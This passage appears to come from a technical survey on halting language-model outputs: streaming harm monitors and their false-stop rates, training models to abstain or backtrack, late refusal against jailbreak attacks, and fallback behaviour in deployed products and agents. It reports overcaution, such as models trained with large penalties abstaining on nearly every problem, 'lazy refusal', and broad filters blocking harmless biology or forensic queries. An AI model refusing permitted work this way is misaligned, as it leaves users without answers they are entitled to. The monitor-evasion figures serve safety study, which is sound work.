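| Monitor | On time | Late | Missed | Harmless replies stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
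| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |

Forecasting modestly reduced the misses without adding false stops. Labeling by the worst continuation instead of the average raised on-time stops to 95.1% but also raised false stops to 6.8%. Most of these replies are unsafe from the first sentence, so the test is a poor measure of forecasting's main advantage, which is warning of harm that comes later.

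A forecast can also predict harm in a reply that would have ended well. Lenin and colleagues give the example of "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which could lead to a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure. The right estimate depends on which model is writing. StreamGuard's labels come from a fixed mixture of four models, so they may be too high for a cautious model and too low for a careless one. Mishra and colleagues found that models fail on different prompts, which suggests that this mismatch could matter.

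### A small test on toxic sentences

Davidov and colleagues applied their rule to harm in a short experiment. They had Qwen2.5-Math-7B complete the beginnings of sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, a set that researchers use to test for offensive text. Claude then labelled each completed sentence as toxic or not. As they had for mathematics, the researchers trained a probe to predict the final label at every token. They used 500 prompts to train it and another 500 to test it.

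When the rule stopped 30% of the replies, none of the rest were toxic. In the best baseline, the model judged from the prompt whether to answer, and it had to abstain on 60% to reach the same result.

The test can show very little about dangerous replies in practice. At 30% abstention, 350 sentences remain, and even if none of them is toxic, the true rate could be as high as about 0.9%, at 95% confidence. That would be about 9 toxic replies in every 1,000, which is a lot for a service with millions of users.

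The set-up is also unusual because people don't normally use a mathematics model like Qwen2.5-Math to finish sentences from the web. Claude rated the beginning and the completion together, so an offensive beginning could make the whole sentence count as toxic whatever the model added. Offensive language is also easier to recognize than, say, a subtly dangerous set of instructions.

Because the replies were only a sentence long, Davidov and colleagues left out baselines that check at a fixed position. They also didn't compare the rule with a classifier that reads the finished sentence. That would be the obvious alternative for such short replies, since holding back one sentence delays the user only slightly.

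### Holding text back before display

The simplest way to keep users from seeing harmful text is a buffer, meaning text that the model has written but the system hasn't yet displayed. If the display runs 40 tokens behind a model that writes 50 tokens per second, the user waits an extra 0.8 seconds at the start and then sees text at the normal speed. If the monitor flags harmful text within 40 tokens of where it begins, the system can stop the answer before the user sees any of that text.

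The right buffer length depends on how quickly the monitor reacts. Li and colleagues' monitor must flag four tokens before it stops the answer, and because it learned to ignore words such as "the" and "of", those four will usually be spread over a longer stretch of text. Kavumba and colleagues count a stop as on time even if it comes at the last word of the unsafe sentence, so a buffer of one full sentence would keep that sentence from appearing at all in the 92.6% of cases where their monitor stops on time. It would not help in the 4.9% of cases that the monitor misses.

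*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) estimates how much harmful text gets through when a guard checks an answer one sentence at a time. The guard interrupted 95.0% of harmful answers, with a median stop 7% of the way through, and withheld 87.7% of the harmful text. The researchers set the guard's threshold to stop answers early, so a threshold that kept false alarms low would withhold less.

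Zhao and colleagues tested a 40-token buffer with Qwen3Guard-Stream as the monitor. When the monitor flagged the text, the system went back and had the model try again, up to five times. On a test set of mostly harmful prompts, the share of safe replies from Qwen3-4B rose from 47.5% to 85.7%. The retries added an average wait of 70 tokens, or 1.4 seconds at 50 tokens per second. With reasoning on, the safe share rose from 43.8% to 72.0% and the wait was 101 tokens. In ordinary use, most replies would need no retry.

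The monitor must also keep up with the model. Kavumba and colleagues measured 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision for a range of guards. The slowest took almost as long as an 8-billion-parameter model takes to write a token. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from Ant Group, gives an overhead of less than 0.5% for a probe on the writing model's own hidden states. *PGuard* (2026) describes saving time by scoring only every few tokens, though the buffer must then also cover the gap between checks.

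A system can instead hold back the whole reply and check it once. Mishra and colleagues object that this wastes computation on text that the system throws away. The waste is small when harm is rare. If 3.66% of replies are harmful and a monitor could stop each after 18% of its text, it would save only about 3% of all tokens, assuming replies are equally long. The delay is a stronger objection. A user would wait 10 seconds for a 500-token reply that could have started to appear in less than one. That delay may not matter for an email that the system drafts in the background, and a full check would be simpler and more accurate.

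### When harmful replies are rare

If few replies are harmful, even a monitor with a low error rate can stop more harmless replies than harmful ones. Li and colleagues tested their 7-billion-parameter monitor on FineHarm, where about 44% of replies are harmful. It caught 97.2% of the harmful replies and wrongly stopped 2.3% of the harmless ones, so nearly all its stops were correct.

Suppose the same monitor handles 100,000 replies, of which 3.66% are harmful, as in Mishra and colleagues' data. It catches 3,557 of the 3,660 harmful replies, but it also stops 2,197 (2.28%) of the 96,340 harmless ones, so only 62% of the replies it stops are harmful.

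Even 3.66% is probably too high for a general chatbot, because more than half of the prompts in that study were labeled malicious. The table also includes a case where one reply in 1,000 is harmful.

| Share of replies that are harmful | Harmful replies stopped | Harmless replies stopped | Share of stops that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 42,764 | 1,277 | 97% |
| 3.66% | 3,557 | 2,197 | 62% |
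| 0.1% | 97 | 2,278 | 4% |

Whether the false stops are acceptable depends on how bad the harm is. Using the values from the start of this section, each harmful reply prevented counts as a gain of 19 and each harmless reply lost counts as a loss of 1. At 3.66%, the monitor produces a gain of 67,583 and a loss of 2,197, so it is clearly worth using. At 0.1%, the gain is 1,843 and the loss is 2,278, so the operator would do better without it. If a harmful reply were 100 times as bad as a false stop, the monitor would be worth using in both cases.

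The calculation assumes that the error rates stay the same, but they change with the traffic. More than a third of the harmless replies in FineHarm answer harmful prompts, and such replies are harder to judge than a recipe or a travel plan. The false-stop rate on everyday questions should therefore be lower than 2.3%. If one reply in 1,000 is harmful, that rate would have to be about 0.011%, roughly 200 times lower, for nine stops in ten to be right.

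False-alarm rates measured by checking only finished replies leave out the errors that build up over repeated checks. *SentGuard* (2026) defines a stricter measure, the streaming false positive rate, which counts a harmless reply as wrongly blocked if the guard flags it at any point. Li and colleagues' figures include these errors because their monitor counts flags over the whole reply. Mishra and colleagues' best classifier reached 75% precision when 3.56% of replies were harmful, but it checked each reply only once, after it was finished.

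One remedy is to check flagged replies again before stopping them. *PGuard* describes a system in which a monitor that uses little compute scores all the traffic and passes only flagged text to a slower guard that reasons about it. In the last row of the table, the guard would have to check 2,375 replies out of 100,000. Suppose it confirms 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms 5% of the harmless ones. The system would then stop 92 harmful replies and 114 harmless ones, so 45% of its stops would be correct, compared with 4% without the second check. The improvement would be smaller if the monitor and the guard tended to misjudge the same replies, such as answers to a nurse's question about overdoses. The system would also have to pause the display during the second check, but only for the 2.4% of replies that the monitor flags.

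## Training the model to stop by itself

A monitor interrupts the language model from outside and leaves the model itself unchanged. The alternative is to train the model to stop its own answer partway, for instance by writing "I don't know" or a special marker. No second system has to check the answer, but the threshold for stopping is stored in the model's parameters, where the operator can't easily look it up or change it.

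Asking a model in the prompt to be cautious does little to make it abstain. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 models from 2024 and 2025 that "I don't know" would score 0 and a wrong answer would lose up to 100 points. On GSM8K the models still almost never abstained. On the harder GPQA questions, GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 5% to 21%, the largest increase of any model.

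### A reward for "I don't know"

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each training question, and the training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. To discourage guessing, Mohamadi and colleagues give 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. If an answer has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ

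Abstaining gives a reward of 0, so answering has a higher expected reward only when p is above λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is the fallback value r for these rewards. It is 0.5 at λ = 1 and 0.9 at λ = 9, as in the exam scoring described earlier.

The model learns the threshold through comparisons between its answers to the same question, without being given it directly. Suppose λ is 1 and the model writes eight answers, of which two are right, four are wrong and two are abstentions. The average reward is −0.25, so the abstentions score above average and become more likely. If four answers are right and two are wrong, the average is +0.25 and the abstentions become less likely.

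For each penalty, Mohamadi and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. The table gives the results on 2,538 test problems. The last column shows how often the model trained without a penalty correctly answered the problems on which each model usually abstained.

| Penalty λ | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Selective accuracy | Unpenalized model right on abandoned problems |
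|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 88.6% | – |
| 1 | 0.50 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 93.3% | 34% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 93.4% | 41% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 94.0% | 55% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 95.8% | 75% |

A penalty of 1 nearly halved the wrong answers while reducing right answers by less than one per 100 problems. In every row, the figure in the last column is below the threshold, so abstaining was worthwhile on average. At λ = 10, though, the unpenalized model would have solved three out of four of the problems the penalized model abstained on, so abstaining on them makes sense only if a wrong answer really is ten times as bad as a right one is good.

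### When the model stops answering altogether

A large penalty can make a model abstain on everything. Mohamadi and colleagues saw this at λ = 20 on logic puzzles. At λ = 10 on medical questions, their model abstained 99.6% of the time. Abstaining that often may have been reasonable, because none of their medical models reached the required accuracy of 91% even on the questions they answered.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes a clearer failure. The model initially got 70% of the problems it answered right. After training with λ at about 9.4, it abstained on at least 99% of problems, including every one it had previously solved in all eight attempts, where answering should have earned more reward than abstaining. With λ at about 0.6, it abstained on only 1% to 3%. In these runs, the penalty mostly changed how willing the model was to answer in general, and the model learned little about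 which problems to skip.

Collapse is hard to reverse, because a model that almost always abstains produces hardly any answers from which it could learn that answering pays. Arora and colleagues prove that the training signal shrinks in proportion to the probability left for other outcomes. *Abstention as an Action* (2026) lists similar reports from other groups, one of which calls the problem an "abstention trap". Arora and colleagues' remedy replaces the average reward with

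(1 − c)·log(chance of a right answer) + c·log(chance of avoiding a wrong one)

where c is the value of the fallback. The first logarithm falls without limit as right answers disappear, so abstaining every time is never the best policy. The formula also softens the threshold. If an attempt would succeed with a probability q below c, the best policy is to try on a share (1 − c)/(1 − q) of occasions. At c = 0.8 and q = 0.1, that is 22%, whereas the ordinary reward would favour never trying.

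On AIME problems, training with this method at c = 0.8 produced wrong answers 8.9% of the time, compared with 79.1% for training that rewards only right answers. Right answers fell by 3.1 percentage points. The comparison model was right on at most 20.9% of the problems, so this drop equals at least about a seventh of its right answers.

### Rewards that vary with difficulty

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the incentive to abstain for each question. It starts with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The model writes eight responses to the question, and q is the share of correct answers among the responses that don't abstain. *TIAR* then adds 1 − 2q to the training score of each abstention, so an abstention gains 1 point if every attempted answer is wrong and loses 1 if every one is right.

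The adjustment doesn't move the threshold. With the fixed rewards, abstaining already beats answering when q is below 0.5, and the adjustment changes from a bonus to a penalty at that same value. It only strengthens the incentive on questions that are clearly easy or clearly hard.

Pan and colleagues add the adjustment after the algorithm has compared the eight responses. When they instead changed the reward itself, a larger reward for abstaining on hard questions raised the group's average, so right answers stood out less, and accuracy fell by 0.76 percentage points.

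Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B were trained on 656 questions and tested on AbstentionBench. With Llama, the method had a higher abstention F1 than the fixed rewards on 17 of the 31 datasets, close to the 15 or 16 expected by chance. Average accuracy was almost the same (72.6% against 72.7%). Each result comes from a single training run. Scaling the adjustment by 0.3 gave much worse results than scaling it by 0 or 0.5, which suggests that runs differ a lot by chance. The evidence that varying the reward helps is therefore weak.

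*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) applies a related idea to models that search for information. It bases the reward for refusing on the model's earlier success rate on each question, and lowers that reward when refusals become too common. This is meant to prevent "lazy refusal", since refusing takes far less work than a many-step search.

### Whole-response rewards don't teach when to stop

All of these rewards score the finished response. "I don't know" gets the same reward after 10 tokens as after 4,000, and the reward doesn't identify the token at which the answer went wrong. So the training teaches the model whether to answer, but not at which token to stop.

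Models trained this way sometimes give up partway. On one of Mohamadi and colleagues' logic puzzles, the model trained with λ = 10 followed the reasoning that had led the unpenalized model to the solution, then gave up one step before reaching it. The length limit probably added to the pressure to stop. A response that ran past 4,096 tokens lost λ/2 points, and the prompt told the model to write "I don't know" if it couldn't reach a clear answer within 4,000 tokens. This may be why 59% of the 44 abstentions the researchers examined mentioned time or effort.

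### Breaking off with "Unsure from here"

Training data must mark the point where the model should stop. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) builds such data from the model's own answers. The model answers a question with a known solution, and a second model, Llama3-405B, compares the answer with that solution to find the first wrong step. The method replaces that step and everything after it with "Unsure from here", then trains the model on the result. The bad pencil trace would become "24 × 15 is 24 × 10 plus 24 × 5. Unsure from here." In biographies, where one false statement doesn't make the next one false, the method deletes the false statements and keeps the rest.

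One wrong answer may be bad luck. In the pencil sum, V was still 0.9 just before the mistake, so a model trained to stop there would usually abandon an answer it would have got right. The researchers therefore sample five answers per question and edit the best, second-best or third-best. If they use the best, the marker appears only when all five answers contain a mistake. If they use the third-best, it appears whenever at least three do, which makes the trained model more cautious.

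The tests covered biographies, mathematics, medicine and programming. Tuning a single Llama3-70B model for caution raised the share of correct statements and steps in its answers from 51% to 87%. But those answers contained only 25% of the correct content a full answer needs, about half as much as after ordinary training. This measure also counts the correct opening of an unfinished solution, which is of little use to someone who needs the final number.

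The labels are fairly accurate. On mathematics, Llama3-405B misplaced the first error by about 0.6 steps on average, in answers of five or six steps.

### Refusing late in a harmful answer

Ordinary safety training biases models towards refusing early, because its examples nearly always refuse in the opening words. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) counted refusals by Llama3-8B-Instruct under six kinds of attack. Of 480 refusals, 478 began within the first five tokens, so the model rarely refused once an attacker had got it past its opening.

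The paper's remedy, an early example of training for late refusal, uses pairs of harmful and safe responses to the same harmful request, but never rewards the model for producing the harmful words. In one part of the training, the model receives the beginning of the harmful response, cut off at a random length, and learns to continue with the safe one. In the other, it learns to give "sorry" a high probability at every position in the harmful response.

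For Llama3-70B, the average success rate of the attacks fell from 70.6% to 8.8%, while the average helpfulness score went from 81.9 to 81.4. Attacks that disguise the request as computer code still worked 21.5% of the time. The helpfulness score covers mathematics, general knowledge and everyday requests, so it wouldn't show whether the model had started refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous.

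### Taking harmful text back

A model can also learn to withdraw what it has written. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trained models to produce a reset marker, after which the system discards all the earlier text and the model starts again. To make training examples, they cut each harmful response off at a random point, repeating this until a safety classifier judged the remaining text unsafe, then added the marker and a safe response. Models trained only to imitate these examples reset on at most 2.4% of the safety test prompts, so the researchers then trained on pairs of responses, favouring a reset after unsafe text and discouraging one after safe text.

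With this second stage, unsafe replies from Llama-3-8B fell to 1.5%, compared with 5.2% after the same training without resets. But the model reset on 49.9% of the test prompts, so many resets were probably unnecessary. Users waited an extra second on average for the first useful token. On ordinary requests, the models almost never reset.

Starting again is wasteful when one sentence in a long answer is harmful. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) lets the model go back to any point and replace the harmful part. Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, simplify this to a command that deletes the last X tokens. They first train on safe answers with harmful passages inserted, then use reinforcement learning with a language model as the judge:

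| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes safe text and deletes nothing | 1 |
| Writes harmful text and leaves it in | −1 |
| Deletes harmful text and continues well | 1 |
| Deletes harmful text and continues badly | −0.2 |
| Deletes harmless text | −0.5 |

Unlike a reward for "I don't know", this reward depends on which part of the answer the model removes. Suppose the judge would find the latest passage harmful with probability h, and that everything after it will go well. The average reward is h − 0.5(1 − h) for deleting the passage and (1 − h) − h for keeping it, so deleting is better when h is above 3/7, or 43%. With the values used earlier for harmful replies, the threshold for stopping was 5%. An operator worried about serious harm would therefore need a much larger penalty than −1 for keeping a harmful passage.

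The method still worked well in tests on five models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. On harmful requests, it reduced the attack success rate from between 24% and 28% to 1% or 2%, compared with 14% to 17% after training on the prepared examples alone. For attacks that insert harmful material partway through an answer, the rate fell from at least 68% to at most 7%, but training on the prepared examples alone did just as well.

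Sel and colleagues also blocked the delete command in one trained model, which raised its attack success rate on harmful requests from 1% to 18%. Blocking the command only in the middle of answers raised the rate to 7%. This is good evidence that the ability to delete partway through an answer matters, beyond any general caution the training produced.

### Trained stops compared with monitors

A model that stops by itself needs no extra computation per token, which is a clear saving over a separate guard with billions of parameters but a negligible one over a small probe. The computation needed for training varies widely. *High Accuracy, Less Talk* needed 5 to 6 hours on one graphics processor to fine-tune a model of 7 to 9 billion parameters, not counting data preparation. Pan and colleagues used 107 processor-hours, and Sel and colleagues used about 800. Training also requires control of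 the model's parameters, which customers of a closed model rarely have.

An operator can change a monitor's threshold in seconds, while Mohamadi and colleagues trained a new model for each penalty. They also tried one model with the penalty stated in the prompt, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separate models.

One reason such training can fail, according to He and colleagues, is that many algorithms divide the differences in reward by their standard deviation. If half the responses to a question are wrong and half are abstentions, the resulting scores are −1 and +1 whether the penalty is 1 or 9, so the model can't learn to treat the two penalties differently. He and colleagues removed this division and gradually scaled down the largest rewards and penalties during training. When they raised the accuracy target in the prompt from 0.1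 to 0.9, a 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from 19% to 49% and its selective accuracy from 68% to 81%, which was on average 9 points short of the highest target. Piché, Milios and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Learn Self-Restraint Through Iterative Self-Reflection*, also report that changing a target accuracy changes how their trained models behave.

A special marker is easier to adjust, because the model computes its probability at every position. Zhang and colleagues subtracted 5 from the reset marker's raw score, which divides its odds by about 150. This removed most of the delay and left safety about the same. Subtracting 20 doubled the share of unsafe replies. An operator could also use the marker's probability as a monitor's score and choose a threshold from a calibration set.

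Mohamadi and colleagues compared their models with an external threshold on the confidence that another trained model stated with each finished answer. At λ = 10, their model got 62.9% of the problems right and 2.8% wrong, while the other model with the threshold got 42.7% right and 2.6% wrong. They set the threshold to its theoretical value of 0.91 and didn't tune it. Lowering it to 0.83 would have closed about a third of the gap in average reward. A probe that reads every token might do better or worse than either method.

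**Legibility to the user.** A model that stops in words can give a reason, whereas most monitors produce only a score. But the reason may not be informative. Mohamadi and colleagues found that their models used similar phrases whether abstaining avoided an error or gave up a problem that a less cautious model could often solve. *Abstain-R1* (Zhai, Liang and Kang, 2026) rewards a model for abstaining on unanswerable questions and for correctly identifying what is missing. The user can then supply the missing information, such as the number of boxes in the pencil question.

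Training can change answers that have nothing to do with stopping, whereas removing a monitor restores the original model's behaviour. GPT-5 preferred the answers of a model trained with "Unsure from here" to the original's 66% of the time for biographies, but only 42% to 45% of the time in the other three areas. Either approach can make a model refuse too often. An operator can adjust a monitor's threshold the same day, but a model that has learned to abstain on everything may need retraining.

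## What the user gets after a stop

After a monitor or the model itself stops an answer, the system must decide what to do with the text already written and what to offer instead. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* mentions three options: summarize the reasoning to show where the uncertainty is, ask the user to clarify the question, or abstain. The system can also try again, or pass the question to another model or a person. This choice determines the fallback value r, so it also affects when the system should stop.

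### Keeping or withdrawing the text

Keeping the partial text makes sense when each part is useful by itself, as in the earlier biography example. The system should mark where the answer broke off, or a reader may mistake the fragment for the whole answer. Half a calculation is little use, and half a program can do damage if someone runs it, so it is usually better to withdraw the text in those cases.

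According to a reply in *'finish_reason': 'SAFETY'*, an undated thread on Google's developer forum, the Gemini chat app does something like erasing the whole response so far and telling the user that it can't answer. This isn't an official description. As alternatives, the reply suggests breaking off with a notice or starting again with a different prompt or model.

The user may already have copied down "240 + 100 = 340", so stopping is more useful if the system also warns that the sum was probably wrong.

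### Asking for the missing fact

If a question is ill-posed, the model helps the user most by saying what is missing. Suppose the pencil question leaves out the number of boxes, that users supply it 80% of the time when asked, and that the model then answers correctly 90% of the time. If a correct answer is worth 1 and we subtract 0.05 for the extra exchange, asking is worth 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.67, while a bare "I don't know" may be worth close to 0.

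Zhai and colleagues trained Abstain-R1, a model with 3 billion parameters, to give this kind of reply. They first used 4,600 worked examples written by a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, and then used rewards. On an answerable question, a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0 and "I don't know" scores −1. On an unanswerable question, "I don't know" scores 0.3, plus 0.7 if a second model judges that the explanation matches a reference explanation of what is missing. Correct formatting earns a separate point.

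The table gives results on their test of about 2,900 questions. The last column counts replies that both abstained and correctly explained why.

| Model | Right, answerable | Abstained, answerable | Abstained, unanswerable | Correctly explained, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, the starting model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 44.4% |
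| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| Same training, no unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, examples in the prompt | 70.8% | 15.0% | 66.2% | 60.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.6% | 8.5% | 52.2% | 46.5% |

When Abstain-R1 abstained on an unanswerable question, its explanation was right 81% of the time. In the pencil example, if a wrong explanation never leads to a right answer, asking is worth 0.81 × 0.72 − 0.05 = 0.53.

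Much of the improvement doesn't require training. With five examples in the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, the starting model gave correct explanations for 44% of the unanswerable questions. Adding unanswerable questions to the training also lowered accuracy on answerable ones. Abstain-R1 was more accurate on these than the starting model, but about 10 percentage points less accurate than a model trained the same way without unanswerable questions.

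Removing the reward for a correct explanation lowered the share of unanswerable questions that received one only from 55.1% to 50.2%, while removing the worked examples lowered it to 8.5%. Another language model, o4-mini, judged the explanations, so the results don't show whether users could act on them. Abstain-R1 finishes its reasoning before it abstains, so a system that stops earlier would need an extra step in which the model explains what is missing.

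### Trying again or handing the question on

A second attempt makes sense when the first one failed through bad luck. In the pencil example, V was 0.9 on the prompt alone and 0.1 after the slip, so a second attempt is worth 0.9 minus the cost of the extra tokens. If the model solves a problem only one time in ten, a second attempt is worth at most 0.1, and the question should go to a stronger model or a person. A person suits questions where a mistake would have serious consequences and the user can wait.

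Retrying can also work after a stop for harm if sampling led the model into a harmful reply. If the request itself triggered the stop, sending it to the same model again usually leads to another refusal, so Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* advises developers to use a different model.

The fallback model should be stronger than the first when the risk is a wrong answer, but it can be weaker when the risk is harm. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) describes sending flagged requests from Claude Fable 5 to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology and so can't help a malicious user as much.

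If a weaker model takes over after a stop and still answers harmless questions, a false stop loses much less. Without the weaker model, and with the values used earlier, including −19 for a harmful reply, the system should stop when the chance of harm exceeds 5%. If the weaker model refuses harmful requests and its answer to a harmless one is worth 0.8, a false stop loses 0.2 instead of 1, and the threshold falls to 0.2/19.2, or about 1%.

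The second model can start over or continue from the partial text. Continuing reuses the tokens already written and fits what the user has seen, but it also keeps any mistakes in them. After a refusal by Fable 5, developers using AWS, Amazon's cloud service, can either resend the original request or add the interrupted text for the second model to continue.

### How deployed products behave

Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, as of 23 November 2026, describes what happens when a classifier interrupts a streamed reply from Claude 4 or a later model. The developer's program receives the stop reason "refusal", often with a policy category such as "cyber" and a short explanation. The example response in the 2025 version gave no reason. Refusals continue until the developer resets the conversation by removing or rewording the turn that triggered the refusal, or by clearing the history. Anthropic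 advises developers to write a user-friendly message for these cases.

As of 24 November 2026, Anthropic tells developers to discard any partial text. Developers can instead set up an automatic fallback, either by naming up to three models or by letting Anthropic choose. With streaming, the partial text stays, and the fallback model continues from it. Without streaming, the response omits the partial text, and the fallback model answers without seeing it. In both cases, Anthropic charges for what the first model wrote before the stop.

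After a fallback, Anthropic's system may also send further requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. A false stop can therefore deprive the user of several answers from the better model, and a value of r based on a single answer leaves out the later losses.

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, as of 16 October 2026, the Claude apps make a similar switch by default. An Opus model answers the blocked request, and the app shows a notice explaining the switch and a label naming the model that answered. If the user has turned switching off, the conversation pauses, and the user can edit the message or send it to a less capable model. Anthropic calls these safeguards "intentionally broad", and that breadth is easier to justify when users still get a useful answer after most false stops.

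As of 23 November 2026, OpenAI's *Safety checks* warns developers that the company may delay a streamed response to check it if the user might be violating its policies. If the response fails the check, the user sees none of it. However, as of 25 November 2026, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns customers with a zero-data-retention agreement that an error may arrive in the middle of a stream.

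OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* (as of 31 July 2026) suggests that users whose content doesn't appear try a narrower request that leaves out unnecessary exploit details or laboratory procedures. OpenAI adds that rewording a request doesn't change whether it is allowed.

According to Google's *Safety settings* (as of 27 October 2026), the Gemini API returns an error instead of the blocked content. During streaming, the error arrives as an event. The example error message includes a request to change the input and try again. For Google's cloud service, *Safety and content filters* (as of 25 July 2026) lists a reason code for each kind of stop, such as harmful content or sensitive personal information. The filter also clears the response's content field.

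AWS's undated page *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes that developers can choose between. In the default mode, the system holds each part of the response until it passes the filters. The asynchronous mode avoids this wait, but the user may see text before the check is complete.

### Agents that stop halfway

An agent that acts through tools can leave a task half done. Suppose it is moving a customer to a new phone company and stops after cancelling the old contract. The customer has no phone service and would have been better off if the agent had never started. The value of stopping can therefore be high before the first irreversible action, fall below zero after it, and rise again once the new contract is in place. The best time to check whether to stop is before each irreversible action.

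*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested whether letting agents quit makes them safer. Its 144 tasks used simulated tools for banking, health records, door locks and similar systems. The instructions were harmless but left out something important. In one example, a user asks the agent to give Alice Smith delivery access, and the agent may let in the wrong person. The model Qwen3-32B scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

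The researchers compared three prompts on 12 models, counting one model with and without reasoning as two. One prompt didn't mention quitting, another allowed it, and the third required the agent to quit if it couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. Compared with the first prompt, permission alone raised safety by 0.17 points on average. The firm instruction raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The table shows the effect of the firm instruction on five of the models.

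| Model | Tasks quit | Safety, before and after | Helpfulness, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 35% | 0.88 → 1.30 | 1.05 → 0.92 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 |

The average loss of helpfulness is small partly because open models that rarely quit became slightly more helpful. The six proprietary models lost about 0.10 points of helpfulness on average, though they gained 0.64 in safety. Most models also started with a helpfulness score of only about 1 out of 3, so quitting could not lower it much. Every task contained a risk, so the test doesn't show how often the same instruction would make agents abandon routine work.

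The weak effect of permission alone fits the pattern in *AgentAbstain* of agents that find a reason to stop and carry on anyway.

Pausing can be better than quitting because the agent can resume once someone has checked its plan. For agents that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions, OpenAI advises developers to review each proposed action before it runs and to pause ambiguous or high-risk changes for human approval. If no review is available, the agent should not go ahead.

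Some agents switch models partway through a task instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from mid-2026, reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. The system then switched to Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and recorded the switch in a separate log, so someone who read only the response would not have known about it.

### Trust in the answers that get through

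Davidov and colleagues raise two concerns about abstention that works well. The first is that users may assume the system always stops when it is unsure, and so trust every answer it completes.

This could leave users worse off than without a monitor. In the earlier table of 100 pencil questions, the model alone gives 40 wrong answers. If users check every answer and catch three-quarters of the mistakes, they believe 10 wrong answers. With the monitor, 16 wrong answers get through. Users who keep checking as before will believe only 4 of them, but users who stop checking will believe all 16. An operator could reduce this risk by telling users how often the remaining answers are wrong, which is 23% of the time here.

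Davidov and colleagues also worry that stops may fall unevenly on different types of problem or groups of users. An average can conceal this. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback, in a launch statement quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. But the testing company Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. In June 2026, Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch, though Fable 5 later answered it normally.

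Anthropic reports in a later system card that Fable 5.1's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, though they still trigger more readily than Opus 5's. As of 16 October 2026, the company did not recommend either Fable model for professional biology research or drug development.

Other companies' filters can also affect one profession more than others. *Azure AI Foundry Agent* (JDA, 2026), posted on Microsoft's help forum on 17 February, describes a case at a forensic engineering firm. A violence filter cut off the agent's responses when staff searched for past cases such as forklift accidents.

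False-stop rates could also differ between groups of people, for instance if a monitor is less accurate in some languages. The operator can find such differences by using the background audit described earlier to compare rates across subjects, languages and groups of users. Separate thresholds could even out the rates, but the operator would need enough calibration data for each group.
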